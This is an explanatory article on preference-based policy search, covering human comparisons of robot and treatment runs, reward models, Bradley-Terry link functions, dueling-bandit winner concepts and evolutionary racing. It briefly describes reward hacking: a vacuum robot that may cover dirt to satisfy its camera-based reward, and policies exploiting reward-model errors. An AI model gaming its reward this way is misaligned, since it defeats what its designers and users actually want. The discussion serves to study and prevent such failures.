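# Policy search from human comparisons of whole policies or their runs

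## Searching for a policy when people can only say which behaviour is better

Policy search from human comparisons is a family of machine-learning methods that improve an artificial agent when people can recognise good behaviour but cannot score it numerically. A person watches two recorded episodes, each from a different version of the agent, and says which is better. An algorithm uses the answers to decide which version to keep and what to try next. Researchers developed these methods in the early 2010s, largely on small robots and simulated patients. A related approach uses the same answers to fit a scoring function, called a reward model, and then trains the agent to score well on it. The two approaches require different amounts of people's time and make different assumptions about what a person's answer means.

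### A robot in a maze

In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) worked with a small wheeled robot that had to cross a maze and reach a target, with only limited infrared sensors to find its way.

The state is the robot's situation at a given moment, including its position, its heading and the walls around it. The sensor readings usually carry less information than the state, because two different corridors can produce the same readings. An action is what the robot does next, such as setting each wheel's speed. A policy is the rule for choosing the robot's action from what it observes. Most policies have adjustable numbers called parameters. In a very simple policy, each wheel speed is a weighted sum of the sensor readings, and the weights are the parameters. Changing one weight may make the robot follow the left wall instead of bumping into it.

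If the robot starts at the maze entrance and moves for 200 steps, the complete log of its states and actions is one run (the literature also uses "rollout", "trajectory" and "history"). The same policy can produce different runs because wheels slip, the starting position varies a little, and some policies pick their actions partly at random. A policy and a maze together fix a probability for every possible run. To calculate it, start with the chance of the starting state, then multiply at each step by the chance that the policy picks the logged action and the chance that this action leads to the next logged state. A run is therefore a sample of a policy's behaviour, and a person who prefers run A to run B has compared two samples.

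Ordinary reinforcement learning has no need of such a person. After each step the agent receives a number, the reward, and the return of a run is the sum of its rewards:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return, so finding a good policy depends on someone having written the right reward function.

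### What number to give a patient's death

Choosing a reward is awkward even for the maze. If an untrained robot gets ten points for reaching the target and nothing otherwise, it has no guidance until it gets there by luck. Points for moving closer to the target will reward a robot for stopping in a dead end right beside it. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, call the first difficulty reward shaping, because the reward has to guide the agent towards the goal as well as define it. The second is an instance of reward hacking, where an agent scores well on the measure without doing what the measure was for. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera detects no dirt, and so may cover the dirt up.

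In a harder case from medicine, Zhao and colleagues built a simulation of cancer treatment in 2009 and had to assign a reward to the patient's death, which they set at −60. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, call this a "striking though telling example" of how arbitrary a reward can be.

A bigger penalty would not help much, because an agent that maximises expected return will weigh any finite penalty against other rewards. At −60, one extra percentage point in the risk of death lowers expected return by about 0.6 points, so a dose that gains more than 0.6 points by shrinking the tumour is worth the risk. Whoever picks the penalty therefore decides, intentionally or not, how much tumour reduction justifies a given risk of death. An infinite penalty would express the idea that death must be avoided above all else, but Wirth and colleagues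 point out that it breaks the standard algorithms. Every treatment with some chance of death then has an expected return of minus infinity, so the algorithm cannot rank a careful treatment above a reckless one.

If a patient lives in one case history and dies in another, a doctor can say which is better without giving either a number. Fürnkranz and colleagues give an example from robot soccer, where a corner is worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in, though it's hard to say by how much. The doctor may be unable to choose, however, if one treatment leaves a smaller tumour and the other poisons the patient less. Fürnkranz and colleagues allow for this by letting some pairs of runs stay incomparable, which is impossible with a numerical return.

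People can often judge behaviour they could not carry out themselves. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares them to a sports coach who helps an athlete perform at a level the coach could never reach. The difficulty of judging also depends on what is being compared. In the maze, a judge might compare two turns at a junction, two corridors as places to be, or two whole runs. Wirth and colleagues consider whole runs the least demanding to compare, because the judge can look at how each one turned out. To compare two turns, the judge has to foresee where each would lead.

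A person who judges a whole run doesn't have to assess each step, so that work is left to the algorithm. A judgement of a 200-step run doesn't show which steps led to it. Researchers call this the temporal credit assignment problem, and the methods below differ in whether they try to solve it.

### Three routes from answers to a policy

Wirth and colleagues sort the field by what the algorithm learns from the judge's answers.

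A learner can search directly for policy parameters whose runs agree with the judge's answers. Starting in 2013, Busa-Fekete and colleagues did this by comparing candidate policies with each other and ranking them. In 2012, Wilson and colleagues kept a probability for every setting of the parameters and raised it when that setting's own runs were closer to the run the judge preferred than to the one the judge rejected. Their method needs a measure of distance between two runs, and a good one can be hard to find. For example, two runs that reach the target by opposite sides of a maze are far apart if distance is measured by position, though a judge may think them equally good.

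The robot can learn a preference model, which takes a state and two possible actions and predicts which action the judge would favour. Fürnkranz and colleagues generate the training data by trying each action in a state, following the current policy from there on, and comparing the resulting runs. The action that began the better run is treated as the better action. To choose an action, the robot uses the trained model to compare every pair and takes the action that wins the most comparisons. Fürnkranz and colleagues see this as a compromise between learning a precise value for every action, which is more than the robot needs, and learning only the single best action, which gives no information about which other actions might be worth trying.

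Alternatively, the algorithm can learn a utility function, which gives each run a number that is higher for runs the judge prefers. Such a function exists as long as the judge can put all the runs in one consistent order. The main advantage is that the algorithm can score runs no person has watched, but those scores may be wrong and mislead its search for a policy.

Preference models and utility functions are both surrogates, or learned stand-ins for the judge. The most important kind of utility function here is a reward model, because it scores every step, so ordinary reinforcement learning can then train the policy.

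### The direct loop

In its plainest form, the direct route goes like this for the maze robot:

1. Start with a handful of candidate policies, which here means several settings of the robot's weights.
2. Pick two candidates and run both from the same starting point for the same number of steps.
3. Show a judge the two recordings and ask which is better. This is one duel.
4. Write down the answer and go back to step 2, until there are enough duels to rank the candidates.
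5. Use the ranking to make new candidates, for example by changing the winners' weights slightly at random, and begin again.

The duels estimate the probability that a judge prefers a random run of one policy to a random run of another. If one setting of the weights wins 14 of 20 duels against another, its estimated win probability is 0.7. At the end, the search returns the policy with the highest total of win probabilities against its rivals.

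The algorithm doesn't need a reward, a map of the maze or a theory about which step in a run pleased the judge. If a policy wins, the algorithm keeps all of it. But this takes many human answers. Five candidates make ten pairs, so if each pair fights 20 duels, one round takes 200 answers and ten rounds take 2,000. Wirth and colleagues make the same complaint about the ranking methods they review: a new pair of policies needs new duels, because the old answers give no information about that pair. They also observe that direct search, in the work up to 2017, suited policies with a moderate number of parameters, typically fewer than a hundred, which includes a robot with a few weights per wheel but excludes a deep neural network.

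### The reward-model pipeline

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) judged it impractical for a person to supply the reward for all of the hundreds or thousands of hours of experience their agents needed. So they trained a neural network to predict the person's judgements.

The policy first acts and produces runs. The program cuts short clips from these runs, one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks one, calls them equal, or says that they cannot be compared, in which case the program drops the pair. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each observation and action a number so that the clips people preferred have the higher totals. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect as much of this predicted reward as possible. The changed policy produces new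 runs, which supply new clips for the person to compare. These steps all run at the same time, so the reward model is still changing while the policy trains on it.

Another reason, besides accuracy, to keep collecting new comparisons is that the policy, as it improves, reaches situations that the reward model has no data on. The predicted reward there may be mistakenly high. Christiano and colleagues report that collecting comparisons during training stopped the policy from exploiting such errors.

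In the direct loop, people's answers determine which policy survives. In the pipeline, their answers change the reward model, which is then used to update the policy. The policy can go through many updates between one answer and the next. This saves human effort, but it is also dangerous because nobody has looked at those updates.

The direct loop above starts both robots in the same place, since otherwise a judge might credit a policy for an easy start. Wirth and colleagues wrote that they knew of no algorithm that could handle comparisons between runs with different starting states, but the clips that Christiano and colleagues used generally begin in different states. Christiano and colleagues concede that this makes the answers harder to interpret, but report that their method still works.

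### From a difference in score to a chance of winning

Fitting a score to people's answers requires an assumption about how the two relate. This assumption is called the link function, and it turns the difference between two clips' scores into the probability that a judge prefers one to the other. For example, it determines whether the judge always prefers a clip with a slightly higher score or prefers it only a little more than half the time.

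The usual choice is the logistic curve. Write d for the total score of clip A minus the total score of clip B. Then

P(judge prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. When d is 0, the judge is equally likely to pick either clip, and when d is 1, the judge picks A about 73% of the time. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often the stronger one wins. Fitting the reward model means choosing the scores that make people's answers as probable as possible.

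Differences in score have meaning only as predictions of which clip the judge will prefer. Adding five points to every clip's total leaves the differences, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. A gap of one point means that the judge will prefer the higher-scoring clip 73 times in 100, but it doesn't measure metres travelled or tumours shrunk.

The logistic curve implies that judges almost never err once the difference is large enough, which is not always a good assumption. Christiano and colleagues didn't believe it held for their judges, so they assumed that 10% of answers are random. This caps the chance of preferring the better clip at 95%, and a difference of 1 gives a chance of about 71%. Wirth and colleagues list several other curves in use, including the cumulative normal distribution and a step function that treats every answer as error-free.

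Ranking policies by how many duels they win needs no link function, because it never turns wins into a score. But a method can learn a policy directly and still assume a link function, as Wilson and colleagues' does when it uses a cumulative normal curve to turn distances between runs into probabilities of preference.

### Where the methods began, and where the boundary runs

The field began with two papers at the same European machine-learning conference in 2011, one by Akrour and colleagues and the other by Cheng and colleagues. In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, Cheng and colleagues (2011) trained a model to rank the actions available in a state, and this grew into the 2012 framework of Fürnkranz and colleagues. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) had the expert compare each new demonstration with the best one so far. Wilson and colleagues published their method the same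 year. Busa-Fekete and colleagues presented their evolutionary search over ranked policies at a workshop in 2013 and in a journal in 2014.

Some of these methods keep only rankings of policies, so they are policy search from comparisons in the strict sense. Others learn a reward for each step and pass it to a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which is the rival approach, reward modelling. The disagreement is over how to classify methods that learn one score for a whole run or a whole policy.

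The 2011 method of Akrour and colleagues is hard to classify. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe it as learning directly to rank policies, while Wirth and colleagues, including Akrour, classify it under utility functions. Its score is a weighted sum of the time the robot spends getting each kind of sensor reading, so, as its inventors noticed, the weights can also be read as values for single moments. Wilson's method is similarly hard to classify, since Wirth and colleagues count it as direct policy learning, while Christiano and colleagues read it as fitting a reward, namely closeness to an unknown target policy.

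These cases are better distinguished by what the search algorithm receives, since the mathematical form of the score does not settle them. If the algorithm receives one number per run and uses it to choose between policies, it is still comparing whole behaviours, although a surrogate now replaces some of the human judgements. If it receives a number for each step and uses those numbers to reinforce some actions over others, it is doing reinforcement learning on a learned reward.

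The test shows a difference in what the methods assume. Learning a reward for each step assumes that the judge's opinion of a run is the sum of opinions about its steps, and that the reward model receives enough information about each step to form those opinions. Wirth and colleagues warn that this fails easily when the expert knows more about the situation than the policy does. A judge watching our robot from above can see that it has taken the wrong corridor, but a reward model that works from single infrared readings must give that corridor the same reward as the right one if both produce the same readings. A judge may also dislike a robot that drives in circles, even though no single step of a circle is wrong. A ranking of whole runs can reflect both complaints without any special provision.

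One can repair the reward model by giving it more input, such as the whole sequence of observations, as Christiano and colleagues mention. When the assumption does hold, rewards for single steps are easier to carry over to other tasks, and they let the algorithm learn from runs that no judge has compared. Wirth and colleagues thought them more suitable wherever nobody can supply a compact, well-defined set of policies to search.

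## Turning judgments of single runs into a ranking of policies

A judge compares two runs, but the search has to choose between two policies, each of which can produce many different runs. Suppose one maze robot reaches the target slowly every time, while another usually gets stuck but occasionally arrives very fast. Even a correct ranking of every possible run of both robots wouldn't settle which robot to keep, because it doesn't show whether the occasional fast run makes up for the failures.

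Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2014) call the missing step "lifting" the preference from runs to policies, and they use a simple rule for it. Take one random run of policy A and one random run of policy B. Then

A beats B if P(judge prefers A's run) > P(judge prefers B's run)

One rule ranks policy A above policy B if a run of A is more likely to win a comparison with a run of B than to lose it. If the judge always picks one of the two runs, this means that A wins with probability above one half. The rule suits a search that receives only comparisons, but it ignores how much better one run is than another, so its ranking can differ from a ranking by average return. It can also rank policies in a circle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A.

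### Winning most duels with a lower average

Suppose policy A always gets a return of 1, while policy B gets 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4, so B's mean return is 4. A judge who always prefers the run with the higher return picks A whenever B gets 0, so A wins 60% of the duels even though B's mean is four times as high.

*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a more extreme example. One policy gets a reward of 1 in 10% of its runs and 0 in the rest, while another always gets 0.01. The first policy's mean reward is ten times the second's, but it loses 90% of their single-run comparisons.

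Now replace the exact judge with one who errs as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. When B gets 0, A leads by one point and the judge picks A 73% of the time. When B gets 10, it leads by nine points and the judge picks A about once in 8,000 duels. A's win probability is

0.6 × 0.731 + 0.4 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.44

So B now wins most duels, though neither policy has changed. The judge often misses A's small advantage but almost never misses B's large one, so the size of the advantage affects the result. A stays ahead only if the judge notices a one-point lead more than about five times in six, since 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5. A careful judge and a hasty one can therefore rank two policies in opposite orders even if they have the same opinion of every run. This means that training judges better may change the ranking as well as make it more reliable.

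Xu and colleagues identify two special cases in which duels agree with expected return. In the first, the margin of every duel is proportional to the difference in return (a linear link function), so the average margin is proportional to the difference between the mean returns. If A's chance of winning rises linearly from 0 when it trails by ten points to 1 when it leads by ten, A wins 35% of the duels in the example. In the second, the environment is deterministic and the judge picks the better run with a fixed probability. If the policies are also deterministic, each has only one run from a given start, so ranking runs is the same as ranking policies.

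For their own algorithms, Xu and colleagues assume more generally that whenever one policy has the higher expected return, its margin is at least a fixed multiple of the difference in expected return. They add that Bradley-Terry models satisfy this assumption. That is true if the model is applied to the policies' expected returns, but the assumption can fail when a judge compares single runs. If every return in the example doubles, the Bradley-Terry judge prefers A in 53% of duels, even though B's mean return is 8 and A's is 2.

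### Three policies in a circle

Suppose each of three policies gets one of three returns, all equally likely:

| Policy | Possible returns | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

Each duel between two policies has nine equally likely pairings of returns. A's 2 and 4 each beat B's 1, and its 9 beats all three of B's returns, so A wins 5 times in 9. B's 6 beats two of C's returns and its 8 beats all three, so B also wins 5 times in 9. C's 3 beats A's 2, and its 5 and 7 each beat A's 2 and 4, so C wins 5 times in 9 against A. So A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

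The exact judge in this example is consistent about runs. The circle arises because each policy's results vary by chance, and Xu and colleagues prove that such circles can occur even when no judge ever errs. Noise in the judgments doesn't reliably remove them either. With a Bradley-Terry judge, A beats B in 50.3% of duels, B beats C in 53.0% and C beats A in 53.0%. A search that replaced its current policy whenever a challenger won a majority of duels could go from A to C to B and back to A forever, even if it identified every majority correctly.

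A judge's preferences can also go round in a circle when chance plays no part. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who assesses a robot's position, speed and stability and prefers whichever option is better on two of the three. They also note that a group's majority preferences can be circular even if every member has a consistent ranking, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. A model that gives each run one score can't reproduce these circles, however many answers it learns from, because scores always put the runs in a single order.

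### Ways to pick a winner

Voting theorists have dealt with the same problem in elections where voters compare candidates in pairs. The obvious choice is the Condorcet winner, a policy that no rival beats. Busa-Fekete and colleagues allow it to tie with some rivals, but *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) requires it to beat all of them. Such a winner may not exist, even in real data. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (2015) reports that there is none in the data its experiments take from MSLR-WEB10k, a collection used to study search ranking.

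The main alternatives always give some answer:

| Concept | What it picks | Result in the circle above |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | a policy that no rival beats | none |
| Copeland winner | the policy that beats the most rivals | three-way tie |
| Borda winner | the policy with the highest average win probability against its rivals | three-way tie |
| Smith set | the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it | A, B and C |
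| von Neumann winner | a lottery over policies that no policy beats more than half the time | A, B and C, one third each |

Copeland's count treats a win probability of 51% like one of 99%. If two policies are almost equal, a tiny change in their win probability can reorder the ranking, and according to the 2018 survey by Busa-Fekete and colleagues, the number of duels needed to find the correct ranking can become arbitrarily large. The survey also describes a version that ignores margins below a chosen size but leaves some policies unranked.

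The Borda score is less sensitive because it averages the win probabilities. The plainest form of the direct loop chose a Borda winner, since it returned the policy with the highest total of win probabilities. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* argues for Borda using an example in which the Condorcet winner beats each rival only 51% of the time. Suppose there are ten policies, and a second policy loses narrowly to the Condorcet winner but wins every duel against the other eight. Its Borda score is 94%, against 51% for the Condorcet winner. Most people would probably want the second policy, despite its narrow loss in the direct comparison.

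Both scores depend on which rivals are present. If an exact copy of B joins the circle, A beats two policies while every other policy beats one, so A becomes the sole Copeland winner. A also gets the highest Borda score, about 52%, even though it is no better than before. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) treats this sensitivity to copies as a serious fault, since a set of policies may contain many that are identical. Evolutionary search is especially prone to this problem because it fills its population with near-copies of earlier winners.

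The Smith set avoids this problem, but it may be large, and in the circle it includes every policy. Busa-Fekete and colleagues use it to justify ranking candidates by Copeland's count in their racing algorithm. If there are ten policies and three are in the Smith set, each of those three beats the seven outside, so its count is at least seven. A policy outside can beat at most the six others outside, so its count is at most six. The members of the Smith set therefore always rank above the other policies.

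The von Neumann winner comes from game theory. In the underlying game, two players each secretly choose a policy, and the two policies then duel. The rules treat both players alike, so neither can guarantee winning more than half the time. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that there is a lottery over the policies, called the von Neumann winner, that guarantees winning at least half the time, whatever the opponent picks. In the circle, this lottery picks A, B or C with equal probability. If someone adds a copy of B, the two copies can share B's third. If one policy beats every rival, the lottery always picks that policy.

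With the Bradley-Terry judge, the lottery changes to about 48% A, 48% B and 4% C. A has only a slight advantage over B, and C's small share is just enough to cancel it. This answer has the strongest guarantee against any opponent, and self-play methods for training policies aim for it. But its behaviour varies from one run to the next, which would be hard to defend in a hospital, for example.

How much the choice of winner concept matters depends on the data. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) measured how often the concepts agree over a collection of preference matrices. Copeland and von Neumann winners overlapped in 99.94% of cases, but Copeland and Borda winners in only 51.49%. The first figure overstates agreement, because it counts every option with a positive chance in the von Neumann lottery. Copeland and Borda winners differ often enough that choosing between them means deciding what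 the search is for.

### When a best policy exists

The minimax theorem covers any finite list of policies, but a robot's weights can vary continuously, which gives infinitely many. Busa-Fekete and colleagues prove that a Condorcet winner still exists among randomised policies if the following hold:

- Runs have a fixed finite length, and the possible states can be listed one by one.
- A small change in the parameters changes the actions only slightly, and a small change in an action changes the probabilities of the next states only slightly.
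- The parameters come from a closed and bounded set, such as weights between −1 and 1 with the endpoints included.
- The judge's preference depends only on the states a run visits.

A randomised policy draws one setting of the parameters by lottery and follows it for the whole run. The proof uses the same two-player game, in which each player picks a setting and the payoff is the difference between the two probabilities of being preferred. The continuity conditions ensure that the payoff changes smoothly with the settings, and a known theorem guarantees that such a game has an equilibrium in which each player chooses by lottery. A Condorcet winner among randomised policies is therefore the same as a von Neumann winner.

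Plain policies, without a lottery, require further conditions. The set of parameters must be convex, meaning that any blend of two allowed settings is also allowed. The probabilities of moving between states must also be "uniformly quasiconcave" in the parameters. This requires, among other things, that for any two settings, one makes every possible transition at least as likely as the other does.

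The paper describes this condition as strong, but taken literally it is almost impossible to satisfy. The probabilities of all the transitions out of a state add up to one. If one setting makes none of them less likely than another setting does, it can't make any more likely, so both settings must give the same probabilities. Every policy in the set then moves through the states in the same way, and each is a Condorcet winner only because they all tie. A search over plain policies should therefore not assume that a best one exists.

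*Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) shows that even if someone can rank all probability distributions over runs, with no circles or gaps, there may be no optimal policy. An infinite ordered set can lack a top element, just as there is no largest number below 1. The paper shows that an optimal policy does exist, and that it needs no randomness, if the preferences also satisfy a condition called consistency, which means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, must not reverse the preference between them.

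In a newer result, Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that an optimal policy exists for tasks that go on indefinitely, provided that any fixed way of acting eventually keeps the agent within a single group of states. The judge's preferences apply to single moments, each a state paired with an action, and the comparison between two policies averages those preferences over the moments that each policy visits in the long run. The optimal policy chooses its action partly at random, based only on the current state. No policy can beat it on average, even one that uses the full history.

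They also show how to compute this policy exactly when the dynamics and preferences are known. With ten states and four actions, there are over a million policies that always take the same action in the same state, but their linear program needs only 51 variables. The method requires preferences to apply to individual moments, so it can account for a dislike of driving in circles only if the state records where the robot has been.

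### Runs that tie or cannot be compared

So far the judge has always picked a run. In the simulated cancer trials of Busa-Fekete and colleagues, two treatments in which the patient dies count as incomparable, so if each policy loses half its patients, at least a quarter of the duels give no answer. The two probabilities in the definition then add up to less than one. The authors repair this by giving each policy half a point:

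win probability of A = P(A's run preferred) + ½ P(neither preferred)

Counting a tie as half a win for each policy never changes which policy beats which, because both get the same number of half points. But it moves the win probability in close contests closer to one half. If the judge prefers A in 6% of duels, prefers B in 2% and can't choose in the other 92%, A's win probability is 52%. That is only two percentage points above one half, although A wins three times as often as B when the judge chooses.

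Awarding half a point also doesn't distinguish "equally good" from "impossible to compare". If a doctor can never choose between a treatment that leaves a smaller tumour and one that is less toxic, the formula gives each 50%, the same as for two identical treatments. But a doctor may be indifferent between identical treatments and still care a great deal which of these two a patient gets.

*Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (2022) leaves such policies unranked. It uses a stochastic order, in which one policy ranks above another only if it is at least as likely to reach or exceed every outcome chosen as a threshold, and more likely for at least one threshold. The aim is to find a policy that no other policy outranks in this sense. In the example where A returns 1 and B returns 0 or 10, A is more likely to reach 1 and B is more likely to reach 10,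 so neither outranks the other. This describes the situation fairly, but it doesn't help a search that must discard one of them.

### Why both runs should start in the same place

Starting both runs in the same state removes the luck of an easy start, but it also changes what the win probability measures. Suppose a maze has three equally likely starting points, nothing after the start is random, and the judge always picks the run with the higher return. Policy A gets returns of 4, 6 and 2 from the three points, and policy B gets 3, 5 and 7. If both always begin at the same point, A wins from two of the three. If each draws its own starting point, A wins only 3 of the 9 possible pairings, so the ranking reverses.

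Running both policies from the same starting state tests which one handles that situation better, which is usually what the designer wants to know. Wirth and colleagues describe the method this way, with one starting state drawn for both policies. The formal definition by Busa-Fekete and colleagues, however, draws each run separately, including its starting state. The two versions agree when there is only one starting state, but otherwise they can favour different policies.

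### Win probability or expected return

The best argument for expected return is that ranking by win probability can favor terrible gambles. Suppose every patient survives under one treatment, while another kills 49% of patients and leaves the rest slightly better off than the first would. The second treatment wins 51% of comparisons between single runs. A judge who never errs would give the same answers whether they considered death a thousand times as bad as the small improvement is good or only twice as bad, so no number of these comparisons could correct the ranking.

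The argument for win probability is that it requires only the judge's answers. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that a measure for evaluating a model from preference data should respect people's preferences and weight outputs by how often the model produces them. It proves that only win rates against some fixed comparison, possibly after rescaling each probability, meet both requirements. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) also calls the win rate against a reference policy a natural target, and notes that estimating it doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model to be true.

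Scoring against a fixed reference also ranks all the policies, since each gets a single number. But the choice of reference can change which policy comes first. In the circle of three, C scores highest against A, A scores highest against B, and B scores highest against C.

The two targets are related. In 1982 the decision theorist Peter Fishburn proposed a theory that assigns a strength of preference to each pair of outcomes and takes the expected value of that strength. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) explains that swapping the two outcomes must reverse the sign of the strength, so by the minimax theorem some lottery is at least as good as every other. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) adds that expected utility is the special case in which the strength is the difference between the two outcomes' utilities.

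Win probability with an exact judge is another special case, in which every better run counts equally, however much better it is. In the example of A and B, counting a better run as +1 and a worse one as −1 gives A an average of +0.2, while using the difference in return gives −3. The Bradley-Terry judge is in between, because the strength grows with the difference at first and then levels off. The disagreement is therefore about how much a large difference should count compared with a small one.

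If the Bradley-Terry model holds, one can in principle recover the expected returns from the judge's answers by converting each pair's probability into log-odds before averaging. A's log-odds are +1 against a run of B that gets 0 and −9 against one that gets 10, and the weighted average is −3, exactly the difference between the means. But log-odds of −9 mean that the judge prefers A only about once in 8,000 answers, which is too rare to measure by repeating the duel, so in practice one has to rely on the model's curve.

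Where returns add up across runs, a less demanding remedy is to have the judge compare bundles of runs. Suppose each duel shows two runs of A against two runs of B, and the judge goes by the total. A gets 2, and B gets nothing only when both its runs fail, which has a probability of 0.36. A then wins 36% of the duels instead of 60%, even with an exact judge. Larger bundles favour the policy with the higher mean more strongly, but the judge has to watch more runs for every answer and be able to add up their returns.

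## Ranking a small population of policies and generating the next one

Most of the rules for picking a winner start from a finite list of policies, so a search over a robot's weights has to create its own list and revise it as human comparisons come in. Evolution strategies do this by drawing a few candidates at random, ranking them, and drawing the next few near the best ones.

### Sample, select, update

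Heidrich-Meisner and Igel (2009), in *Hoeffding and Bernstein Races for Selecting Policies in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, searched for control policies with a widely used evolution strategy called CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). For a maze robot with three adjustable weights, one generation goes like this:

1. Sample: draw seven settings of the weights from a bell-shaped cloud around a central setting.
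2. Select: rank the seven policies and keep the best three.
3. Update: move the centre to an average of those three, and adjust the size and shape of the cloud.

The average usually gives better candidates more weight. A common scheme gives the best of three 59%, the second 29% and the third 12%. If their values for the first robot weight are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the centre's new value is about 0.64. The cloud grows when successive moves of the centre point the same way and shrinks when they cancel out. It also stretches along the directions in which earlier moves succeeded.

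These updates use only the candidates' ranking, not their scores. If the three best robots have returns of 10, 9 and 8, the centre moves to the same place as it would if the returns were 1,000, 9 and 8. Busa-Fekete and colleagues noticed that the returns in this kind of search serve only to produce a ranking, so comparisons could produce it instead. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel describe ranking as much less sensitive to noise than estimating a policy's exact performance, or estimating which change of weights would improve it fastest.

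The population can stay small even when there are many parameters, which matters if a person has to rank the candidates. By default, CMA-ES draws 4 + 3 ln(p) candidates for p parameters, rounded down, which gives 7 candidates for 3 parameters and only 17 for 100.

One weakness is that the old candidates don't compete with the new ones. The three survivors are the best of their own generation, but they may all be worse than the policies they replace.

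### A race for the best three

The ranking depends on runs, and chance affects every run. If each policy gets too few runs, the search can keep the wrong candidates, but too many runs waste time on policies that are already clearly bad.

Heidrich-Meisner and Igel dealt with this by racing, a technique that Maron and Moore had introduced in 1994 for choosing between statistical models. The algorithm runs every candidate policy a few times and computes a confidence interval for each one's mean return. To select the best two of six, for example, it accepts a policy once the lower end of its interval is above the upper ends of four others, and discards a policy once two others are clearly better. It then gives more runs only to the policies that are still undecided.

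Heidrich-Meisner and Igel tested this on simulated control problems, including one where a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley. Both racing versions succeeded in more than 80% of 500 trials under all 9 settings tried, while CMA-ES with a fixed number of runs did so under 18 of 32. Racing did worse on a simulated four-segment swimmer, where neither version succeeded. They suspect that they had set the maximum length of a race too high, so that each policy update needed too many runs.

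### The race with comparisons

The preference-based race of Busa-Fekete and colleagues keeps this structure but never looks at a return. It works as follows:

1. List every pair of policies as open.
2. Run each policy that belongs to an open pair once more.
3. Update the estimated win probability for each open pair, giving half a point to each policy when the judge can't compare two runs.
4. Put a confidence interval around each estimate. If the whole interval is above one half, count a settled win for the first policy, and if it is all below, count a settled loss.
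5. Accept or discard any policy whose place is now clear from the settled results.
6. Close a pair if its interval clears one half, or if both its policies already have a verdict.
7. Stop when no pair is open or the policies reach the maximum number of runs, and rank the policies by their settled wins.

The race ranks policies by Copeland's count, the number of rivals each one beats, so the fifth step depends on how many wins each policy could still end up with. Suppose there are seven policies and the search will keep three. Policy A has five settled wins, and four of its rivals have at least two settled losses each. Each policy has six opponents, so those four rivals can finish with at most four wins each. A will therefore finish ahead of them and must be in the top three. Similarly, the race can discard a policy once three rivals have more settled wins than it can still reach.

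The published pseudocode reverses the two tests in this step, so it selects a policy when many rivals certainly rank above it. Swapping the two counts gives essentially the rule described here.

An accepted policy may still need more runs, because undecided policies must be compared with other policies. In the value-based race, by contrast, a policy never runs again once it has been accepted or rejected.

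The design can use ranking procedures other than Copeland's count. *Top-K Selection Based on Adaptive Sampling of Noisy Preferences* (Busa-Fekete et al., 2013) presents a general preference-based race and combines it with three ranking procedures, each with its own way of sampling.

### How many duels settle one pair

The confidence interval comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. After n independent duels, the interval extends on either side of the observed share of wins by

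half-width = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

where δ is the accepted chance that the interval misses the true win probability. With δ = 0.05, the interval is right at least 95% of the time, whatever the true probability is.

Suppose policy A has a 70% chance of beating policy B in each duel, a margin of 0.2 over one half. After 47 duels, the interval's half-width is just under 0.2. If A has won 70% of them, the interval starts just above one half and the contest is settled. But A's observed share is often below 70% by chance, so 47 duels settle the contest in only a little more than half of all attempts.

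For a guarantee, the half-width must be at most half the margin. At 185 duels the half-width is just under 0.1, so the interval is less than 0.2 wide. Any interval this narrow that contains 0.7 lies entirely above 0.5, and at least 95% of such intervals contain 0.7. The inequality is conservative because it has to hold for every possible probability. In this example, 100 duels are enough to settle the contest about 92% of the time.

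Halving the margin quadruples the number of duels:

| True win probability | Duels until half-width equals the margin | Duels until it equals half the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 12 | 47 |
| 0.70 | 47 | 185 |
| 0.60 | 185 | 738 |
| 0.55 | 738 | 2,952 |

An evolution strategy's candidates become more alike as its search distribution narrows, so ranking them takes more duels just as the search gets close to a good policy.

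### Ten candidates and a bound that is too low

A race looks at many intervals, and any one of them may be wrong. Ten policies form 45 pairs. If the race checks every pair after each of 300 rounds, it looks at 13,500 intervals, so allowing each a 5% chance of error would make mistakes almost inevitable. Busa-Fekete and colleagues therefore divide δ by K² × n_max, where K is the number of policies and n_max the maximum number of runs per policy. The half-width becomes

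√( ln(2K²n_max/δ) / (2n) )

For K = 10, n_max = 300 and δ = 0.05, each interval may fail with a probability of only about 1 in 600,000. This correction affects the required number of runs only through a logarithm, which rises from 3.7 to 14.0, so the race needs 3.8 times as many runs. For a win probability of 0.7, the half-width reaches the margin at 175 runs instead of 47, and half the margin at 700 instead of 185.

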